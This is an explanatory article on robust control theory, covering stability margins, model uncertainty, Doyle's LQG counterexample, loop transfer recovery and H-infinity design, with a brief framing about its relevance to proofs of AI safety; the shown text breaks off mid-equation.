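# Robust control theory: guarantees under model error, their dependence on prior bounds, and their use as a precedent for safe AI

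## Feedback, models and what a robustness guarantee says

Robust control theory is the branch of control engineering that designs feedback controllers for physical systems the designer knows only approximately. Engineers call the system under control, such as an aircraft or a distillation column, the plant. They choose one mathematical model of the plant, called the nominal model, and define a set of alternatives around it, called the uncertainty set. They then prove that one fixed controller works for every model in the set. The theory developed from the late 1970s onward, mostly for linear systems. Some proposals for AI systems with proved safety properties have borrowed its form of argument.

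### A loop with numbers

A textbook from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) uses the example of a car holding its speed on a hilly road against a steady wind. The car is the plant. A sensor measures its speed, and the controller subtracts that measurement from the speed the driver has set and turns the difference into a command to the engine. This is negative feedback because the measurement is subtracted, so the engine force increases when the car is too slow and decreases when it is too fast. The slopes and wind are disturbances, which are outside signals that act on the plant and that the controller does not control.

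Suppose the car has a mass of 1,000 kg, and that drag grows by 50 newtons for each extra metre per second. Let v be the deviation from the set speed, u the extra engine force and d the disturbance force. Newton's law gives

1000 dv/dt = −50v + u + d.

The state v is the number (a list of numbers in larger models) that, together with the future inputs, determines everything the plant will do next. A sine-wave force makes v settle into a sine wave of the same frequency, with a different size and a time shift. The transfer function describes both effects at every frequency. For the car it is P(s) = 1/(1000s + 50). With s = jω, where j is the square root of −1 and ω is the frequency in radians per second, the magnitude of P(jω) is the amplification and its angle is the shift. MIT's lecture handout *Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) gives the general formula D + C(sI − A)⁻¹B for a model with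 many states, ẋ = Ax + Bw and y = Cx + Dw.

Let the controller apply 950 newtons for each metre per second of error, so C = 950. Three transfer functions then describe the loop:

- the loop gain, L = PC, which here equals 19/(20s + 1);
- the sensitivity, S = 1/(1 + L);
- the complementary sensitivity, T = L/(1 + L).

A slope of 5 per cent pulls the car back with a force of about 500 newtons. The car loses 500/50 = 10 metres per second without the controller and 500/(50 + 950) = 0.5 metres per second with it. The ratio of the second loss to the first, one twentieth, is S at zero frequency. In general, S is the fraction of a disturbance's effect that remains with feedback. T relates the actual speed to the set speed, and it also passes on the sensor's noise. Since S + T = 1, no controller can make both small at the same frequency.

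Engineers often summarize a transfer function with one number, its H-infinity norm. *Feedback Control Theory* (Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum, 1990) defines this norm as the peak of |G(jω)| over all frequencies. For a stable system, the square of the norm is also the largest possible ratio of output energy to input energy. In the car loop, the transfer function T = 0.95/(s + 1) has norm 0.95.

### Gain margin and phase margin

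Feedback can also make a stable plant unstable. A correction that arrives half a cycle late adds to the error, and if it returns with the same amplitude, the oscillation sustains itself. This happens when L(jω) = −1, which makes S infinite. A Nyquist plot draws L(jω) as a curve in the complex plane, and stability margins measure how far the curve stays from −1.

If the engine responds half a second late, L is multiplied by e^(−0.5s). At 3.17 radians per second, about one cycle every two seconds, a wave then returns half a cycle late at 0.30 of its original size. The gain margin is 1/0.30, or 3.3, so the engine could respond 3.3 times as strongly as the model predicts before the loop began to oscillate. At 0.95 radians per second, the wave returns at full size but 114° late, which is 66° short of half a cycle. That 66° is the phase margin, and at this frequency it is equivalent to a further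 1.2 seconds of delay.

The gain and phase margins are a reserve against error. Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980), in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*, quote the United States military specification for flight control, which requires margins to cover modelling errors, changes in the aircraft from wear or environment, and maintenance mistakes. But each margin covers a change in gain or phase alone. As Doyle and colleagues point out, both margins can be large while the curve still passes close to −1, so that a small change in gain and phase together destabilises the loop. The shortest distance from −1 to the curve accounts for such combined changes, and it equals 1 divided by the H-infinity norm of S. For the delayed car loop it is about 0.65.

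### Wrong coefficients and missing dynamics

A model can have the right form and be wrong only in the values of its coefficients, as when a full load of passengers brings the car's weight to 1,400 kg. This is parametric uncertainty. A model can also leave out behaviour, as the first car model left out the engine's delay. Control engineers call this unmodeled dynamics.

In the car model without delay, the lag round the loop never reaches 180°, so the gain margin is infinite for every positive value of mass and drag. Half a second of delay reduces the margin to 3.3, which means the loop becomes unstable if its gain rises by more than that factor. An engineer who varied only mass and drag in the model without delay, however widely, would never find this instability.

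Missing dynamics usually do most harm at high frequency. If a model omits a delay of 0.1 seconds, the relative error in its transfer function is |e^(−0.1jω) − 1|, which is 10 per cent at 1 radian per second, 96 per cent at 10, and 200 per cent at 31. Other omissions behave much the same way, because slow inputs let a plant settle into behaviour that is easy to measure, while fast inputs excite the flexible parts and small lags that the modeller dropped for simplicity. *Multivariable Robust Control* (Schuster, 2023) lists unknown model structure and order at high frequency among the sources of error. Once the possible error exceeds 100 per cent, the model no longer determines even the sign of the plant's response. The safe course is then to keep the loop gain low at those frequencies, which limits how fast a feedback system can act.

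One might hope to settle the matter by testing the plant on its own and accepting any model that reproduces the test. Three plants from Åström and Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems*, which JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?* works through with software, show why this fails:

P₁ = 100/(s + 1), P₂ = 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²), P₃ = 100/(s − 1).

After a step input, P₁ and P₂ both climb to 100 over a few seconds, and a little measurement noise would make their responses indistinguishable. With feedback C = 1, however, P₁ gives a fast, stable response and P₂ goes unstable. The two extra lags in P₂ have time constants of only 25 milliseconds each, but at 41 radians per second they help delay the signal by half a cycle while the loop still amplifies it by a factor of about 1.2. P₃ is unstable without feedback and responds nothing like P₁, yet under the same feedback the two are nearly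 indistinguishable, with closed loops of 100/(s + 101) for P₁ and 100/(s + 99) for P₃.

So the size of a model error means little until the controller is known. Frank (2018) draws this conclusion from the same examples in *Control Theory Tutorial*. A more cautious controller also helps. With a feedback gain of 0.2 instead of 1, P₂ is stable and has a phase margin of 47° and a gain margin above 4.

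### If the plant lies in the set

Every guarantee in the field has the form "if the true system lies in the uncertainty set, then the property holds." Doyle and colleagues define robustness as a relation between a controller, a set of plants and some characteristic of the feedback system, so calling a controller "robust" is incomplete without naming the set. A controller has robust stability if the loop is stable for every plant in the set, and robust performance if the loop also meets a stated performance requirement for every plant in the set.

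The MIT handout contains a theorem, the zero exclusion principle, in which the parts are easy to see. Let L₀ be the loop gain computed from the nominal model and L the true one. Both must die away at high frequency and have the same number of unstable poles, that is, of modes that grow without any input. Let Δ be a closed, connected set of complex numbers. Suppose that

(a) the controller stabilises the nominal model;

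(b) at every frequency, L = (1 + δ)L₀ for some δ in Δ;

(c) at no frequency does any δ in Δ make 1 + (1 + δ)L₀ equal to zero.

Then the true loop is stable. We can prove this by deforming L₀ gradually into L. The loop is unstable when 1 + L(s) = 0 has a solution s in the right half of the complex plane. By (a), there is no such solution at the start. A solution could enter the right half only by crossing the imaginary axis, which (c) rules out.

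The classical margins are special cases. A gain margin above r means the theorem holds when Δ is the interval from 1/r − 1 to r − 1, and a phase margin above φ₀ means it holds when Δ is the arc of numbers e^(jφ) − 1 with φ between −φ₀ and φ₀.

Conditions (a) and (c) concern only the model and the controller, so a computer can check them. Condition (b) and the condition on unstable poles concern the plant, so no calculation on the model can establish them. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare introduce robust stability by assuming that the actual plant belongs to the uncertainty set. The limit on error that defines the set is therefore a prior bound, which the engineer must supply. Experiments can inform it, but Doyle and colleagues observe that a model ought to cover everything the real system could ever produce, which no finite number of experiments can show. They write that good technique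 makes this "leap of faith" more manageable but never removes it. Ten years earlier, Lehtomaki and colleagues had complained that a model is good only for a certain range of inputs, which its makers rarely state.

The car example shows how narrow a true theorem can be. The theorem proves that the loop is stable if the real car equals the first model plus a constant delay of less than 1.7 seconds. It doesn't cover a car whose engine builds up force gradually, though such a car may also run well.

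The obvious remedy is a larger set, but this can force the controller to cope with plants that cannot occur. To cover any delay between 0 and 0.1 seconds, for example, Doyle and colleagues allow any relative error up to the magnitude of 0.21s/(0.1s + 1). At 1 radian per second, this bound admits errors of up to 21 per cent in every direction in the complex plane, whereas the delay causes errors of at most 10 per cent, all on a short arc. A method is conservative when it gives up performance or rejects safe designs because its set is larger, or its test stricter, than necessary. Doyle and colleagues accept this conservatism because disk-shaped sets keep the mathematics tractable.

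### Worst cases and probabilities

An uncertainty set specifies what can happen without assigning probabilities, and the guarantee holds even for the worst member of the set. In the car loop without delay, any disturbance that never exceeds 500 newtons, however it varies, changes the speed by at most 0.5 metres per second. A probabilistic description would instead assign a probability to each force or candidate model and yield averages or odds. If long slopes produced every force between −500 and 500 newtons equally often, the root-mean-square speed deviation would be about 0.29 metres per second.

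Tedrake (2024), in *Algorithms for Walking, Running, Swimming, Flying, and Manipulation*, defends the worst-case view on the practical ground that it is easier to promise a drone will not crash while gusts stay below 35 miles per hour than to supply a trustworthy distribution of gusts. However, worst-case certificates often understate how well the system performs. The argument is strongest for unmodeled dynamics, where it is hard to justify any probability distribution over the unknown behaviour, and weaker for noise with a long record of measurements. In both cases, a probabilistic guarantee still depends on a premise, since a claim of 99 per cent reliability holds only if the distribution is right.

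### From telephone amplifiers to robust control

The concern with model error is as old as feedback electronics. In the 1920s, long-distance telephone lines needed chains of amplifiers, whose vacuum tubes distorted the signal and drifted with age. Åström and Kumar (2014), in *Control*, recount how Harold Black of Bell Labs, the telephone company's laboratory, addressed this in 1927 by building an amplifier with far more gain than necessary and feeding the output back in reverse phase, using the surplus gain to cancel the distortion. The patent took nine years, partly because the examiners did not believe that a loop with a gain of several hundred could be stable. Such amplifiers often broke into oscillation, or "singing", and in 1932 Harry Nyquist explained why by following sine waves round the loop. Hendrik Bode then introduced gain and phase margins, and found how to keep the phase margin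 constant while the gain of the tubes varied widely. Åström and Kumar call his method the first example of robust control.

Around 1960 research turned to state-space models and optimal control, which computes the controller that minimises a stated cost function. Its standard form for noisy systems was linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. According to Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, the new methods guaranteed stability and optimality if the designer began with a sufficiently accurate model, and by 1975 most doctoral students in control no longer studied the classical methods. The new methods ran into problems in applications. In one classified study, an LQG controller made a simulated Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas.

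The response began in 1975 in Michael Athans's laboratory at MIT, and the field began using the word "robust" the following year. In 1978 John Doyle showed by counterexample that LQG controllers can have arbitrarily small stability margins. George Zames brought the H-infinity norm into control in 1981, partly to make plant uncertainty central to the problem. The norm could measure both model error and the effect of disturbances, but using it for disturbances meant assuming that they always occur at the frequency where the system is most sensitive. Doyle (1996) wrote in *Robust and optimal control* that "We compromised on performance to get one norm that let us do everything."

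## Why optimal controllers turned out to be fragile

The optimal controllers that researchers developed from about 1960 have large stability margins when sensors measure the plant's whole state. But most real controllers must estimate part of the state from noisy measurements, and the margins can then shrink to almost nothing.

### The linear quadratic regulator

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is the optimal controller for a plant ẋ = Ax + Bu whose state x the sensors measure completely and without noise. The designer chooses two weights, Q and R, and looks for the control u that minimises

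J = ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt, from t = 0 to infinity.

The first term penalises deviations of the state from zero and the second penalises control effort. The solution is u = −Kx, with a constant gain K = R⁻¹BᵀX, where X solves the Riccati equation AᵀX + XA + Q − XBR⁻¹BᵀX = 0. For example, the car controller with C = 950 minimises J when Q/R = 997,500, which means J penalises an error of 1 metre per second as much as about 999 newtons of engine force.

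Rudolf Kalman showed in 1964 that every LQR loop with one input satisfies

|1 + L(jω)| ≥ 1 at all frequencies, where L(s) = K(sI − A)⁻¹B.

This follows from rearranging the Riccati equation, which gives |1 + L|² as 1 plus a nonnegative term. The Nyquist curve therefore stays outside a disk of radius 1 centred on −1, which gives both margins. Multiplying the loop gain by g has the same effect on stability as moving the critical point from −1 to −1/g. The disk covers the real axis from −2 to 0, so the critical point stays inside it for every g above one half, and the loop is stable for gains from one half to infinity. A pure phase change can bring the curve to −1 only from a point where |L| = 1, and the points of the unit circle outside the disk are all at least 60° from −1, so the phase margin is at least 60°. MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) combines the two results in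 one condition, that the loop tolerates any relative error δ whose real part is at least −0.5.

According to Safonov and Fan, P. K. Wong extended the gain result to plants with several inputs in 1975, and Michael Safonov and Michael Athans extended the phase result a year later. The guarantee still matters in practice. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) compares an LQR-based flight controller with one designed by backstepping. The two have equally large margins on that aircraft model, but a theorem guarantees the LQR margins at every flight condition a production design must cover.

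The theorem, as MIT states it, requires full and exact measurement of the state, positive weights, and no cross-term between x and u in the cost. With several inputs, R must also be diagonal. Lehtomaki and colleagues construct a two-input LQR with a non-diagonal R and an arbitrarily small gain margin. Time must also be continuous. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) gives a discrete-time LQR that becomes unstable if the gain rises by a fraction 2√R, which is 2 per cent when R = 0.0001.

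Even where the theorem holds, its lower limit of one half doesn't cover an actuator that fails or saturates. Lehtomaki and colleagues trace their research to the Trident submarine's depth-keeping controller, whose loop became unstable when one of its two actuators saturated. A phase margin of 60° also doesn't guarantee that a loop will tolerate any particular delay. Suppose the car's designer raises the weight on speed error about 9,000-fold. The optimal gain rises from 950 to 95,000 and the phase margin remains about 90°, but the delay that would destabilise the loop falls from 1.7 seconds to 0.017 seconds.

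### Estimating the state

The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller drops the assumption of full measurement. The plant is now ẋ = Ax + Bu + w with measurements y = Cx + n, where w and n are Gaussian white noise of known intensity. A Kalman filter runs a copy of the model alongside the plant and corrects it with each measurement:

dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + Bu + H(y − Cx̂).

The gain H comes from a second Riccati equation, which balances disturbances to the plant against sensor noise. The controller then applies the LQR gain K to the estimate x̂ as if it were the state, giving u = −Kx̂.

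If the model is right, no other controller has a lower average cost. The estimation error e = x − x̂ obeys ė = (A − HC)e + w − Hn. The control u does not appear in this equation, so it cannot make the estimate better or worse, and the problem splits into finding the best estimate and then finding the best control for a known state.

If the actuator delivers m times the force in the model, the error equation gains a term (m − 1)Bu. Commands then disturb the estimate, which determines the next commands, creating a feedback path that neither Riccati equation includes. Lehtomaki and colleagues show that the LQR margins would still hold at the plant's input if the filter's internal model changed whenever the plant did, but in practice the filter keeps the old model.

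### Doyle's two-state example

The 1978 counterexample comes from Doyle's *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, whose abstract reads, in full, "There are none." The plant is

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w,  ẋ₂ = x₂ + mu + w,  y = x₁ + n.

Without control, deviations grow exponentially. The disturbance w has intensity σ and enters both states, while the sensor noise n has intensity 1. The cost is the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The designer assumes m = 1.

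Both Riccati equations have simple solutions. The control is u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂) with f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the filter corrects each of its two estimates by d(y − x̂₁) with d = 2 + √(4 + σ). The plant and filter together have four states, so the stability of the loop depends on a polynomial of degree four, whose coefficients must all be positive. Only the last two coefficients depend on m, and they give the conditions

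d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0 and 1 + (1 − m)df > 0.

The second condition requires m to be less than 1 + 1/(df). For q = σ = 60, f and d both equal 10, so the limit is 1.01 and the loop becomes unstable if the actuator is 1 per cent stronger than modelled. The first condition requires m to exceed 0.92, and the complete stability test raises that limit to 0.93. If sensors measured both states, the LQR with the same q would be stable for every m above 0.2.

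More aggressive weights make matters worse. A larger q calls for tighter control and a larger σ for faster correction of the estimates, and each increases df, so the tolerated error 1/(df) shrinks towards zero. The reason is visible in the polynomial, which for m = 1 factors into

(s² + (f − 2)s + 1)(s² + (d − 2)s + 1).

The two roots of each factor multiply to 1, so when one mode becomes faster the other must become slower. At f = 10 the roots are −7.87 and −0.13. The slow mode exists because the cost function penalises only the sum x₁ + x₂, so a state with x₁ = −x₂ can persist with little penalty. As the weights grow, this mode moves closer to instability, while the factor df magnifies the effect of any actuator error. Doyle remarked that designers had often raised these weights as an informal way to make a loop less sensitive.

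Small weights do not make the loop robust in this example either. Because f and d both exceed 4 for all positive q and σ, the loop can never tolerate an actuator that is 6.25 per cent too strong or 12.5 per cent too weak.

### How far the example reaches

The counterexample shows that optimality for one model doesn't guarantee any margin that holds across all systems, so an LQG designer has to check the margins of each design, as designers using classical methods had always done. It doesn't prove that every LQG controller is fragile, and Lehtomaki and colleagues note that some LQG loops have better margins than the corresponding LQR loops. They also reproduce a published design with a phase margin below 10°, and warn that such designs can look quite reasonable to an engineer who examines only their response over time.

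Lee and colleagues call Doyle's example contrived, with no immediate physical application, but they find similar sensitivity in a discrete-time plant that is stable without control. The problem is therefore not limited to unstable plants. In both their stable example and their discrete-time version of Doyle's, they reduce the sensor noise and the penalty on control effort together. Cutting both by a factor of 100 makes the cost about 1,000 times as sensitive to an error in the actuator gain. Better sensors can thus make an LQG controller more fragile, because the optimal design uses their measurements to make more aggressive corrections.

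A similar problem arises in designing controllers for LIGO, the American observatory that detects gravitational waves with suspended mirrors. Each of its detectors has more than 300 controllers, mostly tuned by hand, and the noise they add limits the detector's sensitivity at low frequencies. In *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, MacMillan and McCuller (2026) use LQG to calculate the least noise a mirror-alignment controller could add. The optimal solutions are so close to instability that a small change in the instrument or a numerical error can make them unstable. They attribute this to a combination of factors, including transmission delays, noise that spans 8 to 12 orders of magnitude, and the lack of a natural penalty on actuator effort. They add an explicit robustness requirement to obtain usable gain and phase margins.

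### Loop transfer recovery and its price

Doyle's paper ended by suggesting that designing the Kalman filter for fictitious noise, instead of the plant's actual noise, could restore robustness. Doyle and Gunter Stein developed the idea in 1979, and it became known as loop transfer recovery. The designer adds imaginary noise that enters the plant through B, as the control does, and gradually increases its strength. An error in actuator gain also enters through B, disturbing the estimate through the term (m − 1)Bu. A filter designed for large disturbances through B corrects the estimate quickly, and as the imaginary noise grows without bound, the loop at the plant's input converges to the LQR loop.

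The table shows the effect on Doyle's plant by comparing designs with q = 1, first with the original noise and then with noise that enters only the second state, where the actuator acts.

| Design | Actuator gains m tolerated | Extra phase lag tolerated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LQR, both states measured | 0.47 to infinity | 62° |
| LQG, noise in both states, σ = 1 | 0.92 to 1.06 | 9° |
| LQG, noise at the input, σ = 1 | 0.91 to 1.08 | 9° |
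| LQG, noise at the input, σ = 10⁶ | 0.52 to 6.0 | 51° |
| LQG, noise at the input, σ = 10¹² | 0.47 to 168 | 61° |

The loop's robustness depends on how the noise enters the system. If σ rises to 10¹² with the noise still entering both states, the loop becomes unstable when actuator gain increases by more than about one part in four million.

Recovery requires a high-gain filter. Between the third and the last row of the table, the larger of the two filter gains rises from 4.6 to about one million, which makes the controller react strongly to sensor noise. The filter is also no longer optimal for the actual noise. *A generalization of the Linear Quadratic Gaussian Loop Transfer Recovery procedure (LQG/LTR)* shows for one system that, as the fictitious noise grows, the peak of the sensitivity S falls towards its LQR value while the original LQG cost increases without limit. Designers therefore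 usually stop increasing the fictitious noise early. *Nonlinear Feedback Linearization and LQG/LTR Control* (2025), a study of a generator connected to a power grid, uses a moderate amount to balance recovery against noise rejection. In that system, very large values drive the margins back towards zero.

The method also has limits that no choice of noise removes. The filter in effect inverts the plant, so full recovery is possible only if the plant is minimum-phase, meaning that its transfer function has no zeros in the right half of the complex plane. The method restores margins at the plant's input, and a mirror-image version restores them at the output, but neither version necessarily restores both. Lehtomaki and colleagues add that the recovered margins are inadequate if the gain is so high that the loop remains active at frequencies where the plant's phase is unknown.

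The procedure can fail completely when the error is elsewhere in the plant. *About the loss of robustness of the LQG/LTR compensator* (Ursu and Toader, 2026) reproduces results for a model of an active car suspension in which the suspended mass differs from its nominal value. The LQR design tolerates a mass increase of 382 per cent, the LQG design 3.31 per cent and the recovered design 523 per cent. The LQR and LQG designs also tolerate any decrease in mass, but the recovered design tolerates none. A change of mass alters several coefficients of the model at once, whereas the margins that recovery restores cover only errors at one point in the loop.

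### Optimisation as a basis for design

Recht (2026), in *At least it's an ethos?*, draws on Doyle's result to argue against treating optimal control as a universal recipe for decisions under uncertainty, an ambition the essay associates with reinforcement learning and some advocates of AI. Most problems with many stages cannot be solved exactly, and uncertain measurements make the computation harder. LQR is the tractable exception, but Recht calls its margins "a bit of a mathematical illusion" because they can vanish once the controller has to estimate the state. Recht still values LQR as a framework for design, since adjusting Q and R is easier than adjusting dozens of separate gains. He attributes real robustness to engineering expertise and years of simulation and pilot programmes.

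Recht's claim that estimation makes the policy exceptionally fragile does not hold for all LQG controllers, since one LQG design for the same plant in the table has margins close to those of LQR. Yet that design supports the broader argument, because it became robust only when the designer replaced the true noise with invented noise, and the original cost function gave no reason to make that change. The LQG cost measures average performance on a single model and contains no term for model error. Recht acknowledges that a designer can build robustness into the formulation, as in H-infinity synthesis, but this makes the problem harder both computationally and conceptually.

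## The small-gain theorem and H-infinity design

The H-infinity methods of the 1980s include a bound on model error in the design problem, which LQG does not. They are based on the small-gain theorem, a 1960s result that applies to both linear and nonlinear systems.

### Signals going round a loop

In *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one* (1966), Zames looked for conditions on the separate parts of a feedback loop that would make the whole loop stable, without assuming that the parts were linear or constant in time. The small-gain theorem needs only a measure of the size of a signal. Let ‖u‖ be the square root of ∫u² dt, so that ‖u‖² is the signal's energy. A system that starts from rest has gain γ if ‖y‖ ≤ γ‖u‖ for every input u and resulting output y. For a stable linear system, the smallest such γ is the H-infinity norm.

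Connect two systems with gains γ₁ and γ₂ in a loop, and let outside signals d₁ and d₂ enter at their inputs. The first system receives d₁ + y₂ and produces y₁, while the second receives d₂ + y₁ and produces y₂. Then

‖y₁‖ ≤ γ₁‖d₁‖ + γ₁‖y₂‖ ≤ γ₁‖d₁‖ + γ₁γ₂‖d₂‖ + γ₁γ₂‖y₁‖.

If γ₁γ₂ < 1, moving the last term to the left gives

‖y₁‖ ≤ (γ₁‖d₁‖ + γ₁γ₂‖d₂‖)/(1 − γ₁γ₂).

The same steps bound y₂, so inputs of finite energy produce outputs of finite energy, and the loop is stable. However, we can subtract γ₁γ₂‖y₁‖ from both sides only if ‖y₁‖ is finite, which is what we are trying to prove. Teel, Georgiou and colleagues (2011), in *Input–Output Stability*, solve this problem by cutting every signal off at a finite time. The energy up to that time is finite, and the bound doesn't depend on the cutoff time, so it also holds for the full signals.

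The small-gain theorem requires little information about a missing component. Suppose an engineer designs a controller for a nonlinear plant as if the actuator responded instantly, but it actually lags with a time constant proportional to ε. If the nominal loop settles exponentially and its equations have bounded slopes, the lag and the rest of the system form a loop with total gain εγ₁γ₂. The system is therefore stable whenever ε is below 1/(γ₁γ₂).

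The condition is sufficient but often far from necessary. The car loop without delay, L = 19/(20s + 1), is stable even though its gain is 19. Applying the theorem directly to the plant and controller would require a loop gain below 1, which would remove most of the benefit of feedback. Robust control instead treats the model error as one system and everything else in the loop as the other, and applies the theorem to that pair.

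### Multiplicative uncertainty

To do this, the engineer writes the true plant as

P = P₀(1 + WΔ), with Δ stable and ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ 1.

P₀ is the nominal model, and Δ can be any system with norm at most 1. The weight W is a known transfer function whose magnitude bounds the relative error at each frequency, so |P/P₀ − 1| ≤ |W(jω)|. This form of model error is called multiplicative uncertainty.

Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese note in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* that this set contains models of every order, so it greatly overestimates the error when only a few coefficients are uncertain. They also note that every unstable pole of P must be a pole of P₀, so the designer has to know the unstable poles exactly. Engineers who don't know them exactly use a feedback form instead, P = P₀/(1 + WΔ), in which a stable Δ can move poles across the imaginary axis.

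The model error adds a signal q = WΔu to the plant's input, where u is the controller's output. With no outside signals, negative feedback gives u = −CP₀(u + q), which rearranges to u = −Tq, where T is the complementary sensitivity of the nominal loop. So the signal passes through Δ and W to become q, and then through −T to become u again. Δ has gain at most 1, and the rest of the loop has gain ‖WT‖∞. By the small-gain theorem, the controller stabilises every plant in the set if it stabilises P₀ and

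‖WT‖∞ < 1.

Equivalently, |T| must stay below 1/|W| at every frequency. At frequencies where the model may be wrong by more than 100 per cent, |T| must be less than 1. Schuster derives the corresponding test, ‖WS‖∞ < 1, for the feedback form of the error.

No sharper test exists for this set. The University of Stuttgart's *Theory of Robust Control* proves this by taking any controller with |WT| > 1 at some frequency ω₀ and constructing a plant in the set that it fails to stabilize. The proof chooses Δ so that Δ(jω₀) = −1/(W(jω₀)T(jω₀)), which has magnitude below 1. A sine wave of frequency ω₀ then returns unchanged after each trip around the loop, so the oscillation never dies out. A stable Δ with this value always exists, because the system α(s − β)/(s + β) has the same magnitude |α| at every frequency, and β can be chosen to give the right phase at ω₀.

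But the constructed plant has the worst phase at the worst frequency, and the real plant may be nothing like it. The test can therefore be conservative for a particular plant even though it is exact for the ball as a whole. In one of Schuster's examples, the designer covers an extreme plant with a weight that closely matches its relative error. The test then limits the controller gain to 0.31, although the extreme plant stays stable up to a gain of 0.58.

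### An unmodeled delay

A small example shows both effects. The model is P₀ = 1/s, a plant that simply accumulates its input, and the controller is a gain k. The real plant also has a delay θ, which the engineer believes is at most τ:

P = e^(−θs)/s, with 0 ≤ θ ≤ τ.

The relative error is |e^(−jωθ) − 1| = 2|sin(ωθ/2)|, which never exceeds ωθ, so the weight W = τs covers every delay θ up to τ. The matching Δ = (e^(−θs) − 1)/(τs) is stable and has norm θ/τ.

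The nominal loop has L = k/s and T = k/(s + k), so

|WT| = kτω/√(ω² + k²).

This rises with frequency towards kτ without reaching it, so ‖WT‖∞ = kτ, and the test certifies every k below 1/τ.

At ω = k, where |L| = 1, the integrator 1/s contributes a phase lag of a quarter of a cycle and the delay adds kθ radians. The loop becomes unstable when the total lag reaches half a cycle, at kθ = π/2. For delays up to τ, the true stability condition is therefore k < π/(2τ). With τ = 0.1 seconds, the test certifies gains below 10, but the loop is stable for gains below 15.7.

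At k = 11, which lies between these two values, the test guards against plants like the constructed one, which oscillates at 24 radians per second. At that frequency, its response is 2.2 times as large as the model's and lags it by 90°. A lightly damped vibration could cause this difference, but a pure delay could not, because it doesn't change a wave's amplitude.

Suppose the engineer chooses k = 9, which the test certifies for τ = 0.1, but the delay is really 0.2 seconds. The true limit on k is then π/0.4 = 7.85, so the loop is unstable. It oscillates with a period of about 0.77 seconds, and the oscillation doubles in size roughly every 1.4 seconds. The calculation was correct, but the real Δ has norm 2, so the plant lies outside the set.

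The conservatism provides some accidental protection. At k = 9 the loop tolerates any delay up to 0.17 seconds, which is 70 per cent more than the engineer assumed. But this extra margin exists only because the error is a pure delay, and the engineer cannot count on it if the plant may also contain vibrations.

### Choosing the weight

The weight W is where a prior bound enters the mathematics, and engineers build it in a fairly standard way. They list the plants they consider possible, compute the relative error of each against the nominal model over a range of frequencies, and fit a simple transfer function above the resulting curves. The web text *Uncertainty (in) modelling* recommends the first-order form

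W(s) = (as + r₀)/((a/r∞)s + 1),

where r₀ is the relative error for slow inputs, 1/a is approximately the frequency at which the error reaches 100 per cent, and r∞ is the error at high frequency, often 2 or more. Only the magnitude of W matters, since Δ may have any phase. A low-order W also keeps the final controller simpler.

Its example, which Schuster's lectures also use, is the plant ke^(−θs)/(Ts + 1), where k, T and θ each lie between 2 and 3. The nominal model omits the delay and takes the middle values, 2.5/(2.5s + 1). The suggested weight has r₀ = 0.2, a = 4 and r∞ = 2.5, and it fits well at most frequencies. At 1 radian per second, however, it allows an error of 212 per cent, and the plant with k = 3, T = 2 and θ = 3 has an error of 243 per cent. Schuster multiplies the weight by a second-order correction that closes nearly all of this gap. *Uncertainty (in) modelling* leaves the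 engineer to decide whether the gap matters.

It can matter a great deal, as the delay example shows. The table compares four weights for delays up to 0.1 seconds, where the true limit on k is 15.7.

| Weight | Covers the delay error? | Gains the test certifies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.21s/(0.1s + 1) | yes | below 9.1 |
| 0.1s | yes | below 10 |
| exact size of the largest error at each frequency | yes | below 14.8 |
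| 0.1s/(0.05s + 1) | no, up to 18 per cent too small | below 20 |

Most of the conservatism in this example comes from the convenient formula for W. When W is the exact size of the error, allowing every phase loses only 6 per cent of the usable gain. The last weight is accurate at low frequency and levels off at the correct 200 per cent, but it lets gains between 15.7 and 20 pass the test even though a delay of 0.1 seconds makes the loop unstable at those gains.

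Engineers can also start from measurements. Seiler (2019), in *Robust Control*, plots the measured frequency responses of a voice-coil motor against the simple model used for design. The responses vary from unit to unit, and the model becomes less accurate as frequency rises. Seiler adds that even high-fidelity models miss some of the dynamics, which is a reason to include a general Δ as well as ranges for known coefficients. A later section discusses how far data can justify a particular W.

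### H-infinity synthesis

The test above applies to a controller that has already been chosen. Synthesis instead computes a controller that makes the norm small. Zames proposed the idea in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity* (1981), which treated reducing sensitivity by feedback as an optimisation problem and showed that uncertainty about the plant limits how much feedback can reduce sensitivity.

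The designer first chooses weights. W limits the model error, as before, and a second weight W_P states the required performance: |W_P S| < 1 means that the loop reduces disturbances at least as much as the designer asked. W_P is usually large at low frequency, where W is small. Schuster shows that a loop with one input and one output meets the requirement for every plant in the set exactly when

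|W_P S| + |WT| < 1 at every frequency.

Since S + T = 1, no controller can satisfy this condition if both weights exceed 1 at the same frequency. H-infinity synthesis works with the peak of √(|W_P S|² + |WT|²) because this is the norm of a single transfer function. A peak below 0.71 guarantees that |W_P S| + |WT| is below 1 at every frequency. This shortcut can be very conservative for plants with several inputs or errors at several places. The next section covers the structured singular value, which handles these cases.

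The designer then combines the nominal model and all the weights in one system, the generalised plant:

ẋ = Ax + B₁w + B₂u,  z = C₁x + D₁₂u,  y = C₂x + D₂₁w.

Here w contains the outside signals (disturbances, sensor noise and commands), z contains the weighted errors that should stay small, u is the control and y contains the measurements. The task is to find a controller from y to u that stabilizes the loop and keeps the norm of the transfer function from w to z below a chosen number γ.

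The methods of the early 1980s solved this problem with a series of Riccati equations of increasing size, and often produced very complicated controllers. Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis (1989), in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*, reduced it to two equations of the same size as the generalised plant. Under simplifying assumptions about D₁₂ and D₂₁, which scale the control effort and sensor noise to 1 and keep them separate from the other terms, the equations are

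AᵀX + XA + X(γ⁻²B₁B₁ᵀ − B₂B₂ᵀ)X + C₁ᵀC₁ = 0,

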